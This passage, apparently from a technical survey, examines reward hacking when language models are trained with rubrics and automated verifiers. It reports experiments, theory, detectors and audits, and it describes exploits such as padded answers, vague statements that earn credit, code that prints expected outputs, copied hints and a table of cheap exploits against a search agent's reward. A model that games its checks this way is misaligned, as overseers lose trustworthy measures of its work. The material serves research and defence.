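$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge decides that the criterion holds and 0 if not. A criterion with a negative weight describes something undesirable, and the answer earns its points by avoiding it. CaRR's rubrics for search questions have a safeguard that open-ended tasks lack, because they count only when the final answer matches a reference.

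Suppose a parent writes, "My two-month-old has a fever. What should I do?" A baby that young needs medical help at once. This table shows the points each of three answers earns under an invented rubric.

| Criterion | Weight | Short, right advice | Long, wrong advice | Long, right advice near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get medical help now | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Lists at least three warning signs | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
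| Explains how to take a baby's temperature | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Advises regular feeds | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Recommends aspirin | −3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Reward** | | 0.53 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The second answer advises waiting a day, yet it scores higher than the short one because it covers easier points. The third gives the right advice after two pages of other material and falsely claims that teething causes high fevers. No criterion covers padding or false claims, so the third answer gets full marks. If these three answers formed a GRPO group, their advantages would be −1.02, −0.34 and +1.36, and the update would discourage the short answer most.

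The judge made no mistakes in this example, but it would have if it had accepted "see a doctor if you are worried" as telling the parent to get help now. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the answer's true quality plus bias and random noise. The noise tends to average out over many rollouts, but a policy can learn to write whatever the judge is biased toward.

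### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the two failures separately. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. In each domain, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same answers but did not affect training.

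Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,N_k\,J_k}{\sum_k w_k\,N_k}$$

Here $N_k$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the judge newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the whole panel rejects the criterion with weight 3 and one with weight 1, the rate is 4/10, or 40%.

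| Training judge | Domain | Agreement with the panel, base model's answers | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39% → 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rates start well above the judges' ordinary error rates because most verdicts don't change between checks, and mistakes make up a larger share of those that do. The training reward kept rising after the panel's reward had levelled off, so the policy was collecting more credit that the panel would not give. A rate can also rise because real improvements have become rarer while mistaken credits are as common as before. In medicine, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with rates that started near 39% and rose by about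 25 percentage points.

HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, gave similar results. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still at 31.6% at step 450.

The panel also makes mistakes. On labels from medical and science experts, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on a version of F1 that weights passes and failures equally. GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well, scoring just over 80 in both fields. Some of the 15% to 28% of credits that the panel rejected may therefore have been correct. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

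### Three kinds of judging error

Mahmoud and colleagues had language models describe and sort 53,447 mistaken credits. One criterion in their medical rubrics requires the answer to state that blood plasma increases more than red cells during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The answers in this table are invented, and a lenient judge might accept any of them.

| Error | Share of cases | An answer that should fail |
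|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | "Plasma increases more than red cells during pregnancy." |
| The judge infers something the answer never states | 34.6% | "Mild anemia is common in pregnancy and usually harmless." |
| The answer makes a related but different point | 29.4% | "The body makes more blood during pregnancy." |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from the general difficulty of checking rubrics rather than from weaknesses specific to one model.

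*MetaRubric* (2026) explains that if a judge gives a vague sentence as much credit as the specific advice a criterion requires, the criterion no longer separates the two answers, and the vague one can receive a higher total score because of other criteria. When this happens in many groups, GRPO's updates reinforce generic statements. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also found that models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters learned to satisfy the training judge without writing answers that a stronger judge rated as better.

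### Better by the rubric, worse without it

To study the rubric itself, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from the base model and the medical policy trained with the stronger judge on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when it didn't.

| Quality, rated without the rubric | Base model | Trained policy | Change |
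|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

A better training judge reduced the damage but didn't remove it. Overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 with GPT-OSS-120B. These figures use a slightly different measurement from the table's.

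Which answers judges prefer without a rubric depends on the judge and its instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues told the panel to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which favors the base model's style. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) used two other judges, also without a rubric, to compare an untrained Qwen3-4B with versions trained on rubrics. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model, in 65.7% and 93.6% of comparisons. In science, one preferred it in 90.3% of comparisons and the other in 1.2%. In writing, both nearly always preferred the trained model. The reversal is therefore well supported for medical answers but doesn't hold in every field.

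Whether a policy has hacked its reward depends on what the designer takes as the true objective. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as ending up with a lower true reward than the base policy. The medical policy meets this definition if the true reward is overall quality judged without the rubric. If the true reward is the panel's rubric score, even the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini doesn't meet it, because that score rose from 0.246 to 0.360.

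### Things to include and things to avoid

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics reward answers mainly for what they contain. A rubric can list the facts a good answer should include, but nobody can list every way in which an answer might mislead or ramble. The researchers sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts into inclusion criteria, which ask for something to be present, and avoidance criteria, which ask for errors or unwanted content to be absent. (The remaining 1.1% of the weight fits neither type.)

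| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met by the base model | Met by the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific statements | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All inclusion criteria** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Nothing false | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
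| Nothing else unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All avoidance criteria** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer. Answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. When the same prompts were followed through training, answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to make more factual claims (0.44) and more incorrect ones (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect was not correlated with the number of criteria met (−0.01). This suggests that the policy made more errors mainly because it made more claims.

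The evidence for this explanation is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They trained each configuration once and never changed the balance of the rubric. Their HealthBench results don't establish causation either. Overall quality fell by only 0.24 points on HealthBench, where avoidance criteria have 22.5% of the weight, but the policy had still trained on the original rubrics, so the smaller drop may only reflect different questions.

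Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, did change the reward. They trained the same base model on the same number of medical prompts from the same collection, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the judge. Two of their versions put more emphasis on avoidance, either by raising the weights of the existing avoidance criteria or by adding two general ones, that every part of the answer be necessary and that every claim be correct. Another version scored the answer sentence by sentence. It combined coverage, the weighted share of criteria met, with precision, the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct:

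$$R = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{coverage}}{\text{precision} + \text{coverage}}$$

| Training reward | Coverage | Precision | Wins against the base model | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Standard rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Two general avoidance criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Avoidance criteria weighted more heavily | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
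| Coverage and precision combined | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

GPT-5.4 chose the winners without a rubric, using Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions. The last version did even better under different instructions, winning 84.8% of comparisons.

The result supports the idea that the reward lacked a penalty for padding and errors, but the balance of the weights mattered little. This is probably because a criterion such as "every part is necessary" is pass/fail for the whole answer, so an answer with two unnecessary sentences fails just as one with thirty does. If every answer in a GRPO group fails, the criterion has no influence, whatever its weight. Precision still distinguishes between the two answers, and removing a single unnecessary sentence raises the reward.

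### Can easy points make up for a missed decision?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers a different explanation: the weighted sum lets an answer make up for a missed decision with easy points. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, then measured coverage on HealthBench and appropriateness with physicians' criteria that were not used in training. One of these criteria is that an emergency referral should not be buried in text.

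| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. An answer then earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group, so a reminder about fluids earns no points if the answer misses the emergency. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly helped. Shorter answers can evidently still leave out or bury the decision that matters.

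Before training, the researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the summed reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it.

The weighted sum explains only part of the loss, since even the best version in the table scored more than 17 points below the untrained model. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost. The explanation is also compatible with Ryu and colleagues' results. With grouped criteria, an answer can still use points from one group to make up for a low score in another, and it still loses no points for unrequested material.

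If judges often accept answers that meet only half of a compound criterion, a designer could split the criterion in two. Each half would be easier to check, but the policy could then earn points by meeting only the easier half.

### What happens to a quality the reward omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes the general problem of a reward that covers only some of what a person values. In its model, the state of the world has several attributes, and the person always prefers more of each. The attributes share limited resources, so increasing some eventually requires reducing others. The reward depends on only some of the attributes, and an optimizer pushes it as high as possible.

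The original example is a content recommendation system with four attributes, but two attributes are enough to show the same effect. Suppose an answer's true value is its coverage plus its conciseness. Neither can be negative, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The reward depends only on coverage.

| Stage | Coverage (the reward) | Conciseness | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 6 | 12 |
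| Spare resources used up | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Coverage grows at the expense of conciseness | 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| Highest possible reward | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Optimizing a reward that omits some criteria helps at first, while the policy can improve on the rewarded criteria without sacrificing the omitted ones, and then does harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves a related result for methods that select among a model's outputs without further training. Under the paper's conditions, as an imperfect reward is optimized more strongly, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or reverses direction exactly once.

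Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimizer converges, every attribute omitted from the reward ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the optimizer could lower an omitted attribute a little more and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one. They also show that any fixed, incomplete reward eventually takes the true value to the person below any level the person names, provided two conditions hold. Pushing the attributes far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

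Adding a component can still reduce the harm when the omitted attributes can't fall far. Suppose coverage, conciseness and accuracy, under the same limit of 100 on their squares, all start at 5, so the true value is 15.

| Attributes in the reward | Where full optimization ends | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 10, 0, 0 | 10 |
| Coverage and conciseness | 7.1, 7.1, 0 | 14.1 |
| All three | 5.8, 5.8, 5.8 | 17.3 |

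Adding the second component recovers most of the loss, but only the complete reward ends above the starting value. If accuracy could fall without limit, and each drop freed resources for the other two, the two-component reward would offer no protection.

The assumptions don't always hold for language models. Training usually stops long before the reward reaches its maximum, and some qualities improve together, as when a model learns facts that make its answers both more complete and more accurate. The theory therefore shows that training on a long list of components can still do harm if the list leaves out something that competes with them, but it doesn't predict that a given training run will.

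In the model, an incomplete reward is safe if the omitted attributes stay fixed. In the two-attribute example, holding the omitted attribute fixed would stop the optimizer at a true value of 14. The nearest equivalent in GRPO is the penalty for moving away from a reference copy, but it restrains every kind of change. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a stronger penalty restored appropriateness only by stopping the policy from learning.

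The designer can also change the reward during training. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the designer can keep gaining if the reward always includes the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources, provided the optimizer doesn't waste resources or move too far between updates. In the two-attribute example, the lower attribute always adds more, so the designer should switch to rewarding conciseness as soon as coverage passes 6.

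Agents with many tools may be harder to evaluate fully than models that only write answers. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) proves from five axioms that an optimized agent puts too little effort into qualities its evaluation doesn't cover. In its model, the number of relevant qualities grows with the number of tool combinations, much faster than designers can add checks, so the share of qualities they evaluate falls toward zero. This result assumes that combining tools creates new qualities to check. The problem is smaller if one test of the end state can cover many combinations.

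### When is an imperfect reward safe?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask whether improving the measured reward could make the true result worse. They call a pair of rewards hackable if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each room has its own value.

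| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Values in the reward | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone outranks the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the attic and bedroom together outrank the kitchen alone |

In the first two rows, omitting one room from the reward is safe, but omitting two is not, because the two omitted rooms are together worth more than the one that remains. In the last two rows, the reward includes every room, and the reward in the last row is hackable only because its weights are too far from the true values, so a composite reward can go wrong even when no component is missing.

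These answers assume that the robot always cleans the same rooms. A language model's policy is a set of probabilities, which makes safety much harder to achieve. In the first row, for example, the reward ignores the kitchen. A robot that always cleans only the attic has a reward of 1 and a true value of 1. A second robot, which always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the bedroom nine times out of ten, has an average reward of 0.9 and a true value of 1.9, so the first robot gets a higher reward even though its true value is lower.

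Skalse and colleagues prove that when every such mixture is possible, a reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or ranks them all equal. This holds even if only policies that score close to the maximum are considered. With a finite set of policies, some other reward is always unhackable, though *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects one of the theorem's conditions. Language models aren't limited to a finite set of policies, so adding components can make misrankings rarer or smaller, but it removes them completely only if the combined reward ranks all policies exactly right.

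Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is very strict. A reward is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the difference is tiny or training would never produce either policy. Under GRPO, a reward that ranks a padded answer above a sound one does no harm until the policy starts to write padded answers.

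## How can a designer find out whether a composite reward is being gamed?

Almost every composite reward ranks some bad answer above a good one, so the designer's task is to find the ranking errors that the policy is likely to exploit. The training reward alone can't reveal them, because it rises whether the policy is improving or exploiting an error. A designer can try to fool the verifier before training, compare the reward with independent judgments during training, and check a sample of answers for correctness.

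### Attacking the verifier before training

Software engineers look for bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many odd or malformed inputs. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied this to verifiers. The method takes tasks with known answers and produces faulty outputs in set ways, for example by adding a contradictory answer or repeating a field in a tool call. Two verifiers then score each output, the one under test and a stricter one. Any output that only the first accepts is a candidate exploit. (The renamed train tasks of Helff and colleagues gave them a stricter verifier of this kind.)

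Ray planted common bugs in three verifiers and repaired them one at a time. The table shows the share of wrong outputs that each verifier accepted.

| Verifier | With the bugs | After each repair, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics answers | 83% | Require a marked final answer: 23%. Reject contradictory answers: 23%. Allow less numerical error: 0% |
| Tool calls | 87% | Check the tool's name: 75%. Check argument values: 37%. Reject extra fields: 25%. Reject repeated fields: 12%. Reject text around the call: 0% |
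| Code | 55% | Ignore printed text and check returned values: 26%. Add hidden tests: 0% |

The mathematics verifier took the first number in the output as the answer, so "12 looks tempting, but the answer is 15" passed when the right answer was 12. The code verifier accepted programs that printed the expected result without computing it.

The high rates reflect Ray's choice of test outputs, and the zeros mean only that the repaired verifiers rejected those same outputs. The list of wrong outputs that still pass after each repair is more useful. A search given only the rewards found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 mathematics trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials. The search chose from a fixed pool of templates, and Ray trained no language model, so a language model in training could take longer to find an exploit.

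A low error rate can also mislead. Ray ran 80 faulty tool calls through jsonschema, an open-source validator, which accepted none of them but couldn't parse any of them either. The result is therefore no evidence that it would catch a well-formed call with a wrong value. Another program, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong outputs, all of which mentioned the right value without presenting it as a final answer. Whether that is a bug depends on the format the task requires. A stricter verifier may start rejecting right answers in unusual formats, so a designer should include some among the test outputs.

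Outputs that a designer invents may not resemble what a model writes. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) instead sampled programs from a model before reinforcement learning. The model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, wrote 16 programs for each of 250 training problems from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. Zhang then counted how many of the programs that passed those tests failed the extra tests in MBPP+, a companion set with about a hundred tests per problem.

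This audit takes little compute, and its score for a problem predicted how often rewarded programs would fail the extra tests during training (rank correlation 0.80). On the 77 problems it flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed those tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. The audit is less reliable for hard problems, where only one or two of the 16 programs may pass the original tests.

### Does partial progress predict success?

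A verifier without bugs can still reward the wrong kind of progress. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, using simulated websites for shopping, banking and similar tasks. Each site has a database that the agent can't see. A program breaks a task's success condition into smaller conditions, such as whether the agent has created the right record, and the progress score is the weighted share of those that are met.

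The researchers collected runs from partly trained agents and compared each run's final progress score with whether the task succeeded. One of their measures is the high-progress failure rate:

$$\mathrm{HPF} = P(\text{task failed} \mid \text{progress} > 0.8)$$

If 50 runs end with a score above 0.8 and 20 of them failed, the rate is 40%.

One study compared three progress scores. The first counted visible changes, such as clicks and form edits, and gave high scores to many failed runs. The second came from a language model that judged the visible page. It did better, but it overrated runs in which the page looked right but the database was wrong. The third was computed from the database and tracked success closely: about 70% of runs with a score of 0.7 succeeded, and high-scoring runs failed much less often than under the other two scores.

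The database score had an advantage because its conditions came from the definition of success it had to predict. The agent was also a small network with fewer than 10 million parameters, not a language model. But the test applies to any component. For grounding, it means counting how many well-supported answers are wrong, and such answers were common in EvidenceRL's results.

An agent may legitimately complete four steps and fail at a difficult fifth, so a high rate doesn't prove gaming. The designer has to read some of the failed runs to tell the difference. Confirming that the tasks are possible also helps. When a language model first generated the websites, only 48.6% of tasks had a workable solution. After automatic checks and repairs, 94.8% did.

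### Planting a bias to see when hacking starts

Once training is under way, the designer wants to know when the policy begins to exploit the judge. Real judges have many biases at once and nobody knows the true quality of each answer, so it is hard to test whether a warning method works. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gets around this with CHERRL, a test environment with a planted bias. The reward is

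$$R = J + 0.5\,b$$

where $J$ is an ordinary judge's score and $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer. The features were certain words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and praise of the answer by its own author. The policy trains on $R$, while the researchers also track $J$.

Researchers in one study dated the start of hacking to the first step at which both the average gap between $R$ and $J$ and the share of high-scoring answers with the planted feature passed their thresholds. They repeated this for 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bias in six of eight training runs.

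| Training prompts | Planted bias | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Hacking starts (range) | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 482 |
| Medical | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| Medical | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
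| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 454 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature occurred in good and bad answers early in training. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in bad answers. Within each set of prompts, hacking started later when the ratio was lower. A likely reason is that GRPO reinforces whatever accompanies good answers, so a feature that mostly accompanies bad ones must first overcome that disadvantage. A short pilot run can therefore miss hacking that would appear later. Self-praise took more than 450 steps to emerge, and the medical model that learned it ended with a HealthBench score of 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias.

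The detector is a language-model agent that reads the training log. It is given each step's prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores, but not $J$ or $b$. It compares early outputs with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what changed, measures how common the suspected shortcut is, and narrows down when it began. Its best version's estimates were off from the reference step by an average of 20 steps. Claude Code, a general coding agent, found hacking in all six runs, but its average error was 33 to 70 steps, depending on the model behind it. Monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs, because a single boastful answer can look normal unless it is compared with earlier ones.

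These conditions favor a detector. Each run had one planted bias, and all six runs contained hacking, so the comparison can't measure how often the detector would flag a healthy run.

### Scoring with a second judge

A simpler check is to have a stronger judge periodically score the same answers as the training judge. *Rubric Dropout* used GPT-4o-mini to supply the training reward. Every 20 steps, it had both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost at least 20 times as much per token, score the policy's answers to a separate set of questions.

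On medical questions, Qwen3-8B's scores from the training judge and a stronger judge both rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

The change in the gap matters more than its size. If one judge is always 20 points more lenient, the two curves stay parallel. A fixed bias can't make one curve fall while the other rises, but a stronger judge could cause this if its errors change with the policy's style. Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate is a more sensitive version of the same check because it counts only newly credited criteria.

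Both judges use the same rubric, so the designer still needs comparisons made without it, like those of Mahmoud and colleagues, to find qualities the rubric leaves out.

### What the training record can't reveal

A designer who wants to avoid paying for a second judge cannot, in general, detect gaming from the training data alone, as Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. Suppose a task is to rewrite a string of digits, and the verifier checks only the last two. One designer cares only about those two digits, and another cares about the whole string. For the first designer nothing is wrong, but for the second most of the accepted answers may be errors. Both would see the same outputs, rewards and updates, so a monitor that uses only the training record cannot distinguish the two cases.

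The same argument shows that a designer can't use the record to tell which accepted answers are wrong, or to find a correction that is guaranteed to reduce errors without also reducing right answers. CHERRL's detector doesn't contradict this, because it relies on information from outside the reward: a language model's judgment of what a good answer looks like.

The designer can audit some accepted answers by having a reliable human or automated checker determine whether they are correct. Detecting a problem takes few audits. If 5% of accepted answers are wrong, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong answer.

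Moya and colleagues also use audits to correct training. They add a second push to each update:

$$u = -\lambda\left(I - \frac{g\,g^\top}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\right)\nabla p_{\text{err}}$$

Here $g$ is the direction that most increases the verifier's reward, $p_{\text{err}}$ is the probability of the errors that the audits found, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Following $-\nabla p_{\text{err}}$ alone would make those errors less likely, but it could also make right answers less likely. The bracket removes the part of $-\nabla p_{\text{err}}$ that would change the total probability of acceptance. If the audits cover all the errors and the verifier accepts every right answer, any probability that what remains takes from errors must go to right answers.

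They tested this on the digit task with Qwen2-0.5B. Every prompt included a hint with the correct last two digits and a wrong beginning, and the verifier accepted answers that copied it. They first trained the model by imitation on a mixture in which 30% of the examples were such copies. After 20 rounds of GRPO without the correction, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% when a quarter were audited.

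Checking a quarter is still a lot of work if people have to do it. The task was also easy to audit, because one exploit accounted for the errors and a partial sample represented it well. Rare and varied errors would be harder to cover.

### Hiding some of the criteria

A designer who finds that a policy is gaming a rubric can make the rubric a less stable target. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random share of the criteria at each training step, keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest:

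$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

In this formula, $s_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$, $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, and $m_k$ is 0 if the criterion is hidden and 1 otherwise. All rollouts for a prompt are scored on the same criteria at a given step, because GRPO's comparison between them would otherwise be unfair. An opening summary that satisfies "well organized" then earns credit only on some steps, while an answer that is better in many ways keeps most of its lead in reward.

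Hiding criteria only scales the advantages down, when averaged over many steps and measured before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Any benefit must therefore come from the added noise, which is largest for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. The researchers offer this explanation as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

The table gives averages for steps 400 to 600. Each cell lists the result with no criteria hidden, then with about 30% and 50% hidden.

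| Model and field | Stronger judge's score | Gap between the two judges |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 / 29.2 / 30.1 | 40.3 / 38.7 / 38.4 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 / 56.8 / 57.4 | 37.2 / 29.9 / 29.5 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 / 23.9 / 26.2 | 46.9 / 43.2 / 44.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 / 47.0 / 43.7 | 46.6 / 40.1 / 43.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 / 18.0 / 16.3 | 50.0 / 50.7 / 52.5 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 / 36.8 / 37.8 | 48.1 / 45.2 / 43.9 |

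Hiding criteria slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. The best scores during training were about the same whether or not criteria were hidden. On science questions, the 8B model then lost 21.5 points with the full rubric and 16.4 with half of it hidden. In medicine, the gap didn't shrink for the smallest model.

The medical gains may be due to chance, since nearly every result comes from a single run. A second 4B medical run with half the criteria hidden scored 23.1, compared with 26.2 for the first and 23.2 for the full rubric. The 8B model's gains of 6 to 7 points in science are larger than the 3.1-point difference between those two runs.

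The method changes one line of code and needs no extra calls to the judge. The full-rubric reward on training prompts stayed within a point or two of the baseline. Hiding 60% of the criteria left the 8B medical model 0.5 points below the baseline, probably because too few criteria remained to cover what makes an answer good. A variant that hides similar criteria together raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, though the largest of those gains reversed in the other pair of 4B medical runs.

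Hiding criteria at random could be dangerous when one of them matters far more than the rest. In the earlier rubric for a two-month-old with a fever, if the criterion about getting medical help is hidden, the long answer that advises waiting a day scores 1.0 and the short, correct one scores 0.3. The researchers suggest never hiding such criteria but didn't test this.

### How much harm does a leaky test suite do?

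Zhang's experiment measures the harm from flaws that were already in a widely used set of tests, whereas the verifiers in Ray's study and the digit task had planted flaws. Zhang chose the main analysis before seeing the results, then used GRPO to train two groups of models on the same problems, with the same random seeds and number of steps. One group was rewarded for passing the original MBPP tests and the other for passing the extra tests. Zhang then used the extra tests to grade both groups on 292 new problems.

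After 400 steps, the models trained on the extra tests were 0.20 points more accurate than those trained on the original tests, averaged over five seeds. The upper confidence limit for the difference was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. Two other model families, with 1 to 1.3 billion parameters, also stayed within that margin. Yet the models trained on the original tests had earned 8.37 points more training reward. The weak original tests had inflated the training reward without measurably harming the models.

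This null result has limits. Both groups improved by only about 2 to 3 points on new MBPP problems and less than 2 on the other benchmark, so a true loss of 0.75 points would be a sizable part of that improvement. The stricter tests were also imperfect. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them and found that 47.6% were really wrong. The others failed for reasons such as a faulty test, an invalid input or a time limit.

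The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests didn't grow during training. Zhang looked again over 800 steps in the two other families and found no growth, but could easily have missed a rise of about four points in one of them. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes.

In the digit task and the train puzzles, by contrast, errors took over or kept growing, probably because a single exploit worked so widely. Copying the hint passed the verifier on every prompt, and listing the trains passed on every puzzle, so each success made the same trick more likely on other problems. A wrong Python program that passes three weak tests, however, is usually wrong in a way specific to that problem. Among 55 wrong programs from the largest recurring source of errors, no two were the same. If this explanation is right, the number of errors a verifier makes matters less than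 whether one trick produces many of them.

### A worked audit

The reward for the search agent answering the Palme d'Or question weighted accuracy at 0.6, grounding at 0.3 and consistency at 0.1. The examples below show one easy way to exploit each component. The accuracy exploit resembles the bugs in Ray's study, while the other two are illustrations.

| Component | Cheap exploit | Measurement that would reveal it | Repair |
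|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The agent answers "Japan, Germany or the United States", and the verifier looks for the right name anywhere in the answer | Before training, submit answers that name several countries and count how many pass | Require one marked final answer and reject any that names more than one country |
| Grounding | The agent takes *Gate of Hell* for the first winner, never states that it won the prize, and cites sound pages for its director and his birthplace | During training, track how many rollouts with grounding above 0.8 have a wrong answer | Score the agent against a fixed list of the three needed facts, and pay for grounding only when the answer is right |
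| Consistency | The agent guesses from the film's country and adds "so the director was born in the United States" | Change the director's birthplace in the pages the agent can find, and see whether its answer changes | Delete sentences that state the answer before checking, and require the reasoning to name the director and his birthplace |

The grounding exploit earns a reward of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 for a wrong answer with consistent reasoning. The consistency exploit raises the reward for the guess from 0.7 to 0.8.

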